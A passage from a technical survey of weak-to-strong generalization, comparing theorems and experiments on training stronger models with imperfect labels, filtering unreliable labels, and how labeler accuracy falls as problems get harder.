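The theorem gives a threshold for m. Suppose the student has n² features and the supervisor has n^1.6. Each has √n prominent features, which account for a share n^(−0.8) of the total variance for the student and n^(−1) for the supervisor. The student then ends up guessing at random if m grows more slowly than n^1.1, and approaches perfect accuracy if m grows faster, at least up to n^1.3. In other settings, the student would guess at random if it trained on the n correct labels used to train the supervisor, but succeeds with enough of the nearly random labels the supervisor produces.

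The student can correct the supervisor's labels only if the supervisor's mistakes look like scattered noise in the student's features. Wu and Sahai expect, but don't prove, that the student will imitate the supervisor if the direction of the supervisor's mistakes is moderately prominent in those features, or if the labels far outnumber the features. This matters for language models because common human misconceptions appear throughout the text they learn from, so these misconceptions are probably more prominent than scattered noise.

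### A lower limit for fine-tuning

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about training on weak labels. They model the pretrained student as a mixture of concepts, such as the different personas a language model can adopt. Concept k has coefficients β_k, and the student uses it with probability π_k, answering a problem x with β_k · x plus noise. The developer wants the student to always use one concept, for instance to talk like a pirate. The supervisor uses the right concept but has the wrong coefficients, β_w, so it talks like a pirate but gets facts wrong.

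Fine-tuning pulls the student towards the supervisor's labels, while a penalty of strength η holds it near its pretrained behavior. In this model, the coefficients end up on average as a blend, with weight w = 1/(1 + η) on the supervisor's and 1 − w on the pretrained student's. Write E_w and E_p for the squared errors of the supervisor and the pretrained student, and mark the desired concept with a star. The fine-tuned student's expected squared error is then at least

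w²E_w + (1 − w)²E_p + w(1 − w)(1 − π\*)(1 − β\* · β_w)

No term is negative, so the two biases can't cancel.

For example, suppose two equally likely concepts have coefficient vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The supervisor's vector also has length 1, and β\* · β_w = 0.8. If we measure error by the squared distance between coefficient vectors, E_w is 0.4, E_p is 0.5, and the last two factors multiply to 0.1. With η = 1, the limit is 0.1 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.25, and no other η brings it below about 0.247. Collecting more labels doesn't lower the limit, because it doesn't depend on their number.

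The limit is slightly loose. For η = 1 with unlimited labels, the student's exact error is 0.275, which is still lower than the supervisor's 0.4 and the pretrained student's 0.5. The result is therefore compatible with the optimistic theorems, which guarantee an improvement on the supervisor but don't all guarantee that the error will vanish.

If the supervisor's errors are random instead, the student can drop the penalty and approach the target as it gets more labels, although it needs more labels than it would if they were all correct.

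### Using the student's knowledge to rule answers out

This kind of fine-tuning doesn't use all the information in the student's concepts. In the model, the target is always a weighted average of those concepts, which means it lies in their convex hull. (Here, all the weight is on one concept.) The supervisor's rule generally lies outside the hull. A student with access to its own concepts could replace the supervisor's labels with the nearest answers inside the hull.

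In the numerical case, the supervisor's coefficients are 0.8 times the desired concept's plus 0.6 times a list at right angles to both concepts. The nearest point in the hull is 0.9 times the desired concept plus 0.1 times the other one. Its squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, compared with the supervisor's 0.4. The misfit is 0.38, so Charikar and colleagues' theorem gives the same answer, 0.4 − 0.38 = 0.02. A student restricted to its own concepts satisfies the theorem's assumptions and discards almost all of the supervisor's error, while ordinary fine-tuning lets the student leave the hull and copy that error.

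Somerstep and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which only errors pointing from the target into the hull survive. They present it as an analogy, because nobody can list the concepts inside a language model. In practice, they use refinement instead. The developer puts some of the supervisor's labeled examples into the student's prompt, asks the student a new question, and later fine-tunes it on its answers. They hope the student infers the concept from the examples and supplies the content itself. In one example, the small model Falcon 7B replied in pirate style that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown other pirate examples from the same supervisor, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

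The error bound for refinement has one part that shrinks as the student relabels more questions and another that shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. For a biased supervisor, the second part is proportional to

exp(−n(β\* · β_w)² / 36σ²)

where n is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ² = 1 and an overlap of 0.8, this factor falls to 1% after about 260 examples. With an overlap of 0.4, it takes about 1,040.

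In the persona experiments, GPT-4o graded the students' answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style. Students fine-tuned directly on the weak supervisor's answers picked up the style but lost accuracy, while refinement largely preserved accuracy. The comparison with other methods fits the theory. On questions about common misconceptions, with Llama 2 7B as supervisor and GPT-4o mini as student, refinement scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style. Training through a chain of increasingly capable models scored 3.8 and 8.4. Mixing the supervisor's answers with the student's own, which acts like a larger η, scored 7.9 and 2.4.

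On mathematics problems, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on weak solutions often made it less accurate, while fine-tuning it on refined solutions made it more accurate. The gains for GPT-4o mini were small. The mathematics results are better evidence about hard problems than the persona results. The persona task deliberately separates what the supervisor teaches from what it gets wrong, whereas a developer who wants correct proofs is using the supervisor to teach correctness itself.

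### Reaching the target exactly

Somerstep and colleagues generalized this model in their 2025 paper on the limits of refinement. They call the change from the student's pretrained behavior to its desired behavior latent concept shift. The student's answers for each concept stay the same, but the proportions in which it uses the concepts change. They mainly ask whether a method is a consistent estimator of the desired behavior. Training on a blend of the supervisor's labels and the student's own answers is not consistent, for the same reason as before.

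Refinement isn't consistent either, because the student sometimes infers the wrong concept from the examples. Suppose the developer always wants concept A, but the student uses A only 95% of the time on a typical prompt. Then 5% of the refined labels come from other concepts, even if the student relabels a million questions. This doesn't contradict the earlier bound, which improves with more examples in each prompt, since some error remains at any fixed prompt length.

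A third method, based on deconvolution, can reach the target. It separates both the student's pretrained answers and the supervisor's labels into their component concepts. It then matches each concept in the supervisor's labels to its counterpart in the student and combines the supervisor's proportions with the student's content, discarding all of the supervisor's biased content.

For this to work, the data must determine the concepts uniquely, and the supervisor's version of each concept must resemble its counterpart more than it resembles any other. Even then, convergence can be very slow. In the linear-regression case, Somerstep and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the smaller dataset. Halving the bound therefore takes 256 times as much data.

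The paper describes the method as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. A toy version sorted GPT-4o mini's answers into clusters, found the cluster closest to the supervisor's pirate talk, and fine-tuned on that cluster. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy. But the experiment assumed that the base model mixed a desirable persona with an undesirable one, which made the concepts unusually easy to separate.

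### Why the theorems disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Hunter Lang and colleagues compare the student with its supervisor. Somerstep and colleagues argue that a student has improved only if it also beats its own pretrained version, since a capable model might have outperformed the supervisor before being trained on the supervisor's labels. In their 2025 paper, they require the student to converge to the target. For example, the student that couldn't recognise traps gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 however many labels it sees, so its squared error stays at 0.09 and it is an inconsistent estimator of probabilities. It would still be perfect for a developer who only wants yes-or-no answers, because it always favours the correct one.

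The theories also describe different errors. Hunter Lang and colleagues assume that mislabeled examples have correctly labeled neighbours. In the misfit theorem, the student drops mistakes it can't represent, and in the benign-overfitting model, the mistakes become noise. In Somerstep and colleagues' model, the student can represent the supervisor's bias, and fine-tuning preserves it.

All these theories require the student to already represent something useful, and the optimistic ones work best when it represents the truth well but the supervisor's mistakes poorly. The 2024 model of refinement similarly assumes that the supervisor's coefficients overlap only with the right concept. A student trained on human writing may well violate this assumption by having separate concepts for the truth and for what people would say.

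In the running example, suppose the student's prompt contains the supervisor's labels for hard questions, and the student considers two explanations: the labels are the truth with 30% random mistakes, or they are the supervisor's judgment, with its actual probabilities for noisy questions and traps. Each label favors the second explanation by an average of about 0.088 in log-likelihood, so 100 labels typically favor it by about 7,000 to 1. More examples therefore make the student more certain of the wrong concept. Deconvolution could fail in the same way, because the labels might match "what people would say" more closely than "what is true".

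### When the problems change too

The latent-concept models don't include difficulty. Both papers fix the distribution of problems, and the 2024 model gives the supervisor the same biased coefficients on every problem. The misfit and benign-overfitting theorems also use a single distribution of problems. Coverage expansion comes closest to a theory of both shifts, because it lets the supervisor label some problems, sometimes wrongly, and leave others unlabeled. But it takes the supervisor's error rate as given and doesn't describe how that rate changes as problems get harder.

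*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) studies a supervisor that works outside its training distribution. The supervisor learns from correct labels on one kind of data and then labels another kind. The student trains on those labels and is tested on the same kind of data. The supervisor faces covariate shift, and because unfamiliar data leads it to give wrong labels, the student faces concept shift. This resembles a person moving from easy problems to hard ones, although the images in these experiments are unfamiliar to the supervisor and not necessarily harder for people.

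In the paper's first experiment, the supervisor learned from ordinary photographs and then labeled photographs that had one of 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor. The next table shows accuracy, in percent, from the main image experiments. RAVEN is the paper's own method, here with three supervisors.

| Images labeled by the supervisor | Supervisor | Ordinary student | RAVEN | Student with correct labels |
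|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs like those it trained on | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Medical images from new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images from other periods | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

The ordinary student closes more than half of the gap when the images are familiar, but almost none of it when they are unfamiliar. The supervisor mislabels nearly three quarters of the satellite images, so it must mislabel more than half of at least one class. That violates the assumption Hunter Lang and colleagues make for every class. The shift does less damage in text classification, where the ordinary student beats its supervisor in all five out-of-distribution comparisons, though sometimes by less than a percentage point.

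In RAVEN, the student learns how much weight to give each supervisor. The student first trains on images that all the supervisors label the same way. It then trains on the full set while adjusting both its own parameters and these weights. Although it is never given ground-truth labels, it usually ends up giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor.

This works when the supervisors make different mistakes. Jeon and colleagues mostly used supervisors that differed only in their random starting points, and they acknowledge that this may not capture the diversity of human annotators. People who share a misconception would pass RAVEN's first test by agreeing with one another. In the running example, when three labelers agree on the answer to a trap, they are wrong 93% of the time.

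## Keeping only the labels that can be trusted

RAVEN's first step, training only on labels that all the supervisors agree on, is a simple version of a compromise between the covariate-shift and concept-shift views. In this compromise, a developer collects the supervisor's labels on hard problems, drops the ones that are probably wrong, and trains on the rest. If the remaining labels are all correct, they follow the true rule T and the training data differ from the answer key only in their mix of problems, so the filter has turned concept shift into covariate shift. *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) explains that dropping ambiguous examples changes the distribution of problems, so the developer needs importance weights to correct for it.

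### What a filter does to the labeling rule

Write k(x, y) for the probability that the filter keeps problem x when its label is y. Among the kept examples, the probability of label y given problem x is

S(y|x) k(x, y) / Σ S(y′|x) k(x, y′)

where the sum runs over all possible labels y′. If the filter looks only at the problem, k is the same for every label and cancels, which leaves S(y|x). A filter that drops all proofs longer than ten pages, for example, doesn't correct any labels on the shorter ones. It achieves the conversion only if S and T already agree on the problems it keeps.

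A filter that depends on the label changes the rule, for better or worse. An infallible checker that discarded every wrong label would turn S into T on any problem that the supervisor sometimes gets right. A filter that keeps only labels matching the student's current answer replaces S with the student's current answers. Suppose the student is wrong about a question that labelers answer correctly 80% of the time. The filter discards the 80% of labels that are correct and keeps the 20% that confirm the student's mistake. The student then agrees with all its training labels, so its training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

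Correct labels are not enough if the filter removes whole classes of problem. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) calls an example distilled if it has the label that the best possible classifier would give. It proves that a student trained on enough distilled examples approaches that classifier, provided the student can represent it and every kind of target problem has some chance of passing the filter.

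*Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (2021) uses a rule that is guaranteed to select only distilled examples. Let ρ be an upper limit on the supervisor's error rate on any problem. If one label has a probability above (1 + ρ)/2 under S, the rule keeps the problem and gives it that label. This works because the supervisor's mistakes can raise the probability of a label from one half or less to at most (1 + ρ)/2.

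In the running example, labelers get traps wrong 70% of the time, so ρ is 0.7 and the cut-off is 0.85. Only easy questions pass. Because all the questions in the example have definite answers, a cut-off of 0.7 would also be safe, and it would let through the noisy questions, which are at 0.8. But if labelers got traps wrong 90% of the time, the cut-off would have to be at least 0.9, and the guarantee would again cover only training on easy problems. The developer also has to know ρ, the error rate on the supervisor's worst problems. A developer who assumed it was 0.2 would set the cut-off at 0.6 and keep every trap, each with the wrong label.

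### Where to set the threshold

Most filters give each label a reliability score, an estimate of how likely it is to be correct, and keep the labels that score above a threshold t. Suppose the scores are accurate and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 over the hard problems. The filter then keeps a share 2(1 − t) of the problems, and a share (1 − t)/2 of the kept labels are wrong. Suppose also that the student copies the wrong labels it sees and makes mistakes at a rate q on the problems the filter drops. Its error rate over all hard problems is

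(1 − t)² + (2t − 1)q

| Threshold | Problems kept | Kept labels that are wrong | Student's error if q = 20% | Student's error if q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 15% | 17% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 10% | 16% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0% | – | 20% | 40% |

In both cases the best threshold is 1 − q. At that point, the least reliable label the developer keeps is as likely to be wrong as the student would be without it. However the scores are spread, a label is worth keeping if it is less likely to be wrong than the student's unaided answer, so a developer with a capable student should be stricter about which labels to keep.

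In practice q tends to rise with the threshold, because the kept problems become less like the dropped ones. That favors a lower threshold. If the student got every dropped problem wrong, which the Ben-David bound doesn't rule out, the developer should drop nothing. Random mistakes in the labels also favor a lower threshold, since a student with enough data doesn't copy them.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, observed this trade-off in mathematics. A weak model answered each question ten times. Its most common answer became the label, and the share of attempts that gave this answer became the score. Raising the minimum score for keeping a question made the labels more accurate but cut the average difficulty of the kept questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8%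 of the data to 4.3%. As the filter became stricter, the student's performance first improved and then got worse.

Shi and colleagues therefore added a second round. The student that was trained on the filtered data answers the dropped questions, and the developer keeps the answers it gives consistently. The original strong model then trains on the filtered data and these new answers. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, at the best thresholds.

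| Weak model and student | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | With the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the filter. The second round restores much of the lost difficulty and variety, but it would also introduce any mistake the student makes consistently.

### Filtering by agreement

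Consistency and agreement are popular scores because they don't require true labels. In the running example, they work because labelers agree less about traps than about noisy questions. With unlimited labelers, a developer who requires 75% agreement drops every trap and keeps every noisy question, labeled correctly. The student can then exceed the 80% accuracy ceiling on hard questions if it extends what it has learned to the traps it never saw.

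Suppose 90% of labelers agree on the wrong answer to each trap. A developer who requires 85% agreement keeps only the traps, so every label they keep is wrong. The next table shows a less extreme case, in which 11 labelers answer each hard question and the majority answer becomes the label.

| Labelers who must agree | Kept, if 70% fall for traps | Correct | Kept, if 90% fall for traps | Correct |
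|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 100% | 80.6% | 100% | 79.1% |
| 9 or more | 55.7% | 88.8% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| All 11 | 7.3% | 94.6% | 13.1% | 52.3% |

The accuracy of unfiltered votes barely distinguishes the two kinds of trap, but a strict filter makes the labels much better in one case and much worse in the other. The agreed label on a kept trap is almost always wrong. If the developer instead used the panel only to choose questions and asked a twelfth person for the label, the filter would select on the problem alone, and labels on the kept traps would be right as often as before.

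Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, tested consistency filters with language models as supervisors. They asked the supervisor each question several times, reordering the answer choices or paraphrasing the question, and measured how much its answers varied. One method kept the half of the questions whose answers varied least. The other kept everything but gave more weight to answers that came up often.

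Across four pairs of models and four data sets, filtering beat ordinary training on weak labels in 14 of 16 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The filtered data included several versions of each question, but filtering had the same number of wins, ties and losses when Guo and Yang cut that data to the size of the original set. Reweighting also won 14 of 16 comparisons. Filtering helped most on questions of everyday morality, with Llama 2 7B supervising Llama 3 8B. The supervisor scored 79.0%, the student trained ordinarily scored 60.5%, and the student trained on filtered labels scored 80.9%. Filtering's one loss was on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where it cut Mistral 7B's accuracy from 50.9% to 45.8%.

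These results show that unstable answers are often wrong, but a supervisor that makes the same mistake every time gives stable answers. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their methods may fail if the supervisor is consistently wrong, but argue that human labels are unlikely to be entirely incorrect. That argument isn't strong enough, because in the running example labelers are right on 80% of hard questions and a filter can still backfire because of the other 20%.

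A filter can also compare a label with the labels on similar problems. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022) does this with labels from crude rules. It finds each problem's 20 nearest neighbours in a pretrained model's representation and scores labels higher when they match the neighbours' labels. On benchmark tasks, training on the best-scoring part of the data raised accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. On Yelp reviews, this score selected more accurate labels than one that measured how much the rules disagreed.

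The neighbour test catches isolated mistakes, much as the expansion condition requires, but it would miss a cluster of traps with the same wrong label. Hunter Lang and colleagues also chose how much data to keep by checking performance on a validation set with true labels, so even this filter needed some outside evidence.

### Scores that models learn

A developer with true labels on related problems can train a model to predict which weak labels are right. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, do this with a small network that reads the weak teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer. For general knowledge and mathematics, they trained the network on one benchmark and applied it to others. For chess, they trained it on some puzzles and applied it to others from the same collection.

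The table gives student accuracy, in percent. Every student in a row trained on the same number of examples.

| Task, teacher and student | Random weak labels | Most confident weak labels | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
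| Chess, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In the first chess experiment, the teacher solves only 6.9% of the test puzzles, yet about 95% of the labels that the trust function selected were correct. The selected puzzles were also easier than average. To test whether this explained the gain in student accuracy, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on randomly chosen weak labels for puzzles with the same spread of difficulty. This raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% it reached with the trust function, but lowered that of a 14-billion-parameter student from 38.1% to 35.9%. The easier puzzles therefore explain most of the smaller student's gain but none of the larger student's.

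They also replaced the selected labels with the official solutions, which changed fewer than 5% of them. The largest student then scored 43.6%, still well above the 39.9% it reached with official solutions to random puzzles. The filter therefore selected useful problems as well as accurate labels, so the change in the mix of problems isn't always harmful.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) use science questions with true labels to train a classifier that predicts whether the student, rather than the supervisor, can already answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

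With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, this raised accuracy from 88.1% to 90.6% on science questions, from 80.9% to 83.4% on yes-or-no reading questions and from 81.4% to 83.9% on commonsense reading questions. Students trained on correct labels scored between 89.7% and 93.4%. The method follows the principle behind the best threshold, since it ignores a weak label when the student is likely to do well without it. However, it also lets the student's confident mistakes into the training data.

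### Buying fewer, better labels

Training only on easy problems is the strictest filter, because it drops every hard label. In 2024, Hase and colleagues tested when this works better than training on hard problems, using Llama 2 70B, a leading open model at the time. They trained linear classifiers on the model's internal representations of either high-school or college questions in science, mathematics and computing, then tested them on college questions. In the noise test, where college labels were wrong twice as often as high-school labels, the classifiers trained on high-school questions did better once the error rates reached 10% for high-school labels and 20% for college labels.

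They thought a two-to-one ratio was plausible because estimates of expert accuracy were 89.8% on MMLU, the source of the questions, and at most 72% on a harder graduate-level test. The experiment varied how often labels were wrong but didn't model systematic errors. If systematic errors were common on college questions, training on high-school questions would probably start to outperform training on college questions at lower error rates.

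In the cost test, Hase and colleagues assumed that a college label costs twice as much as a high-school one and compared training sets of 10 to 320 questions. For the same money, easy labels gave better results on hard questions more often than not.

A developer can also buy a mix of correct labels and weak ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, priced a correct label at $1 and a weak model's label at 10 cents, in a fictitious currency. They trained Llama 3 8B first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best mix they found at each budget, averaged over three common-sense tasks.

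| Budget | Student's accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Quantity matters most when the developer has little money for labels, but a developer with enough money should buy only correct ones. With a budget in between, the student learns most of what it can from the weak labels, then improves by training on the correct ones. On MMLU, Llama 3 70B needed fewer correct labels than the 8B model, so quality matters more relative to quantity for larger students.

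With a budget of $257, using the correct labels on the questions that the student was least sure about after the first stage raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, although the difference is within the variation between runs. It made no difference at $1,025. This approach would miss traps that the student had already learned to answer confidently but wrongly. Mallen and Belrose caution that they don't know how closely their tasks resemble ones that challenge human experts.

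### When the supervisor is confidently wrong

A filter works only if mistakes look different from correct answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues argue that scores taken from a model's outputs, such as its stated confidence or its agreement with other models, are often high for confident errors and low for hesitant but correct answers. If this happens mostly on hard problems, a stricter filter raises the proportion of errors among the labels it keeps.

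One reply is to audit the labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues choose the threshold with a small sample of target problems whose true labels they have. If n audited labels score above a threshold and a share r of them are wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at most

r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

They use the lowest threshold that keeps this figure at or below 10%. In their example, it kept 16.1% of the labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. At 95% confidence, a threshold passes after 150 audited labels if none are wrong, or about 600 if 5% are wrong. The bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance, so trying many thresholds on the same sample weakens the guarantee unless the developer corrects for it.

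An audit would quickly expose the traps that fool 90% of labelers, because every label with more than 85% agreement would be wrong. But the bound limits only the average error rate. If the 10% of labels that are allowed to be wrong all came from one kind of trap, a student could learn that mistake perfectly.

Auditing also needs true labels for hard problems. If nobody can supply them, the developer has to calibrate the score on easier problems and hope that the calibration holds on harder ones. The evidence on this is mixed. When the trust function was trained on a standard mathematics benchmark, only 69% of the labels it selected from an olympiad-level benchmark were correct, compared with 98% for general knowledge. Hao Lang and colleagues trained a classifier on science questions and measured how often it scored a question the student could answer above one it couldn't. It did so 89% of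 the time on another set of science questions but only 48% of the time on GSM8K. Guessing would give 50%.

Another option is to use several supervisors and keep the labels they agree on, but how well this works depends on whether they make mistakes independently. In the running example, two labelers are each right on 70% of hard questions. They agree on 66% of the questions and are right on 80% of those. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 58% and be right on 84% of those. In the general-knowledge experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, keeping labels on which two weak teachers agreed raised the largest OLMo2 student's accuracy from 74.7% to 76.7%. For the three largest Qwen3 students, this method did slightly worse than choosing labels at random.

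Supervisors can also abstain when they are unsure, which works if they recognise the questions they are likely to get wrong. They would have to withhold more than 57% of their wrong answers to a trap, and none of their right ones, for the right answer to become the more common label. People are more likely to notice their uncertainty on noisy questions than on traps. If they withheld half of their mistakes on noisy questions and none on traps, labels on noisy questions would go from 80% to 89% correct, but traps would rise from 20% to nearly 22% of the labeled data.

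## How labeler accuracy falls with difficulty

Voting, filtering and most of the theorems work when the supervisor is right more often than wrong on each hard problem. They can fail on traps, which are problems the supervisor usually gets wrong. So a developer needs to know whether accuracy only falls towards chance as problems get harder or drops below chance on some of them, and whether different supervisors make the same mistakes.

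Suppose labelers answer a set of two-choice questions with average accuracy a, and call a question a trap if they get it right less than half the time. Average accuracy only bounds the share of traps. If a is below one half, at least 1 − 2a of the questions must be traps, because labelers are right at least half the time on the others. With an average of 40%, for example, at least 20% are traps. If a is above one half, the share could be anything from zero to almost 2(1 − a). With an average of 70%, there could be no traps, or nearly 60% of the questions could be traps.

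When a question has more than two possible answers, it is a trap only if one wrong answer is more popular than the right one. Most labelers can therefore be wrong on a question that isn't a trap. For example, if 34% choose the right answer and the rest are spread evenly over several wrong ones, the right answer still wins the vote.

### Difficulty bands and item response theory

The simplest way to measure how accuracy changes with difficulty is to sort problems into bands of difficulty and report accuracy in each. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) does this for language models comparing legal cases. Every model scored 100% at spotting surface differences between cases. Scores ranged from 65% to 92% on questions about the role a difference plays in an argument, and from 11% to 34% when the models had to list all the significant differences. A model can get such a list wrong in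 many ways, so the low scores don't show that the models shared a wrong answer.

The result also depends on how researchers choose the difficulty bands. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), nearly all models scored best on questions of medium complexity. They did worst on two kinds of question that the researchers had classed as low in complexity: naming the judge who decided a case, and saying whether a given legal rule exists. Answering each correctly depends on whether the model remembers a single exact fact.

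Item response theory, a standard tool in educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question from how people answer it. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, apply its one-parameter version to language models. A labeler of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain which questions each labeler got right. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the labeler's ability and the question's difficulty, so it is 50% when the two are equal. Guessing is right half the time on two-choice questions, so testers often halve this probability and add one half, which keeps it from falling below 50%.

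| Difficulty | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 1, with a 50% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 88% | 94% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 56% |

In the last column, labeler accuracy falls to chance on hard questions, which is the kind of decline the optimistic theorems need. But the floor at chance is assumed rather than tested against data, and it rules out questions that labelers get wrong more often than they would by guessing. Both versions also assume that more able labelers do better on every question. That assumption fails when a question misleads people who know a little, because they do worse on it than complete beginners who guess.

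Fitting the model also requires an answer key, because each response in the data is marked correct or incorrect. The model can therefore measure supervisors only on problems that somebody else has already solved.

### Estimating skill without an answer key

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate labelers' error rates when the true answers are unknown. Their model gives each labeler a separate error rate for each possible true answer. The algorithm first estimates the answers, for instance by majority vote. It then estimates each labeler's error rates from those answers and uses the rates to weight the votes in a new estimate of the answers. These steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Labelers who often agree with the consensus get more weight.

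In 2009, Whitehill and colleagues added the difficulty of the question. In their model, a labeler of skill α is right with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

Here β is always positive and measures how easy the question is, whereas in item response theory it measures difficulty. A labeler with skill α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.1. As questions get harder, the accuracy of every labeler with positive skill falls towards 50% but never below it.

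This makes the model unsuitable for detecting traps. Suppose ten equally skilled labelers answer a trap, and seven choose the wrong answer. Each vote adds αβ to the log-odds of the answer it supports, so the wrong answer leads by 4αβ, whatever difficulty the model assigns to the question. If the model estimates each labeler's accuracy on the question at 70%, it favors the wrong answer by about 30 to 1. It then lowers its skill estimates for the three labelers who were right. A negative α can represent a labeler who is usually wrong about everything, but the model cannot represent a question that most competent people get wrong.

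Dawid and Skene's model has a related weakness. With two possible answers, the analyst can swap every estimated answer and adjust the error rates to match without changing how well the model fits the data. The analyst therefore has to assume that labelers are mostly right.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a system's quality using the rates at which language-model judges accept right and wrong answers. An extended version lets those rates vary between regions of the output space, which suits supervisors who get worse on harder material. According to the paper, most existing methods either treat the judges' verdicts as the truth or correct them by rules of thumb.

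### When labelers' mistakes define difficulty

Researchers often use labelers' errors to decide which problems are hard, then report that the same labelers are less accurate on hard problems. Some of that decline would appear even if every problem were equally difficult. Suppose ten labelers answer a large set of two-choice questions, and each labeler has an independent 70% chance of being right on each question. By luck, five or fewer labelers will be right on about 15% of the questions, and nine or ten will be right on another 15%. If we call the first group hard and the second easy, accuracy appears to fall from 92% on the easy questions to 46% on the hard ones, which is below chance. A new set of equally accurate labelers would average 70% on both groups.

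The remedy is to sort the questions using one group's answers and measure accuracy with another's. Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty from thousands of models, then tested Qwen3 models, which they had left out of the estimates. The Qwen3 models' accuracy still fell steadily from the easiest band to the hardest. The same procedure could expose shared mistakes. Bad luck in the first group can't lower the second group's scores, so if the second group also scores below chance, the questions mislead both groups.

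Researchers can avoid the circularity by judging difficulty from the question itself, but this works poorly. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to sort 1,443 questions from a college admissions test into easy, medium and hard. The best setup's agreement with the official levels was 0.578, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4, a more capable model, tended to underestimate difficulty. A supervisor with this bias would be poor at predicting which questions others will get wrong.

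### How well people label hard problems

The best-known comparison of experts with non-experts comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein et al. (2023) reported that people who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% of the questions right. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite having full web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

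The experts' accuracy rises to 74% if we discount clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards, so about a quarter of their errors were slips that a second or third expert would probably correct. The non-experts stayed above chance on average, so their labels carry some information, but the average doesn't show whether their wrong answers were spread across the options or concentrated on one. GPQA Diamond, a popular subset, can't settle this because it was built from questions that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, so a low non-expert score there is a result of the selection.

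Supervisors check answers more often than they produce them. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) recruited people online, mostly non-experts, to judge models' answers to problems in addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting text. Participants marked each answer as correct, incorrect or evasive, or said they were unsure. The researchers measured difficulty in a separate survey, where people estimated how likely an average person was to fail, so the difficulty scale doesn't depend on the checkers' mistakes.

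People reliably caught wrong answers only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is straightforward. In the other areas, they often accepted wrong answers even when the questions were easy. They also didn't reject more answers as questions got harder, even though the models made more mistakes. The models date from 2023 or earlier, but the finding about people is less likely to be out of date.

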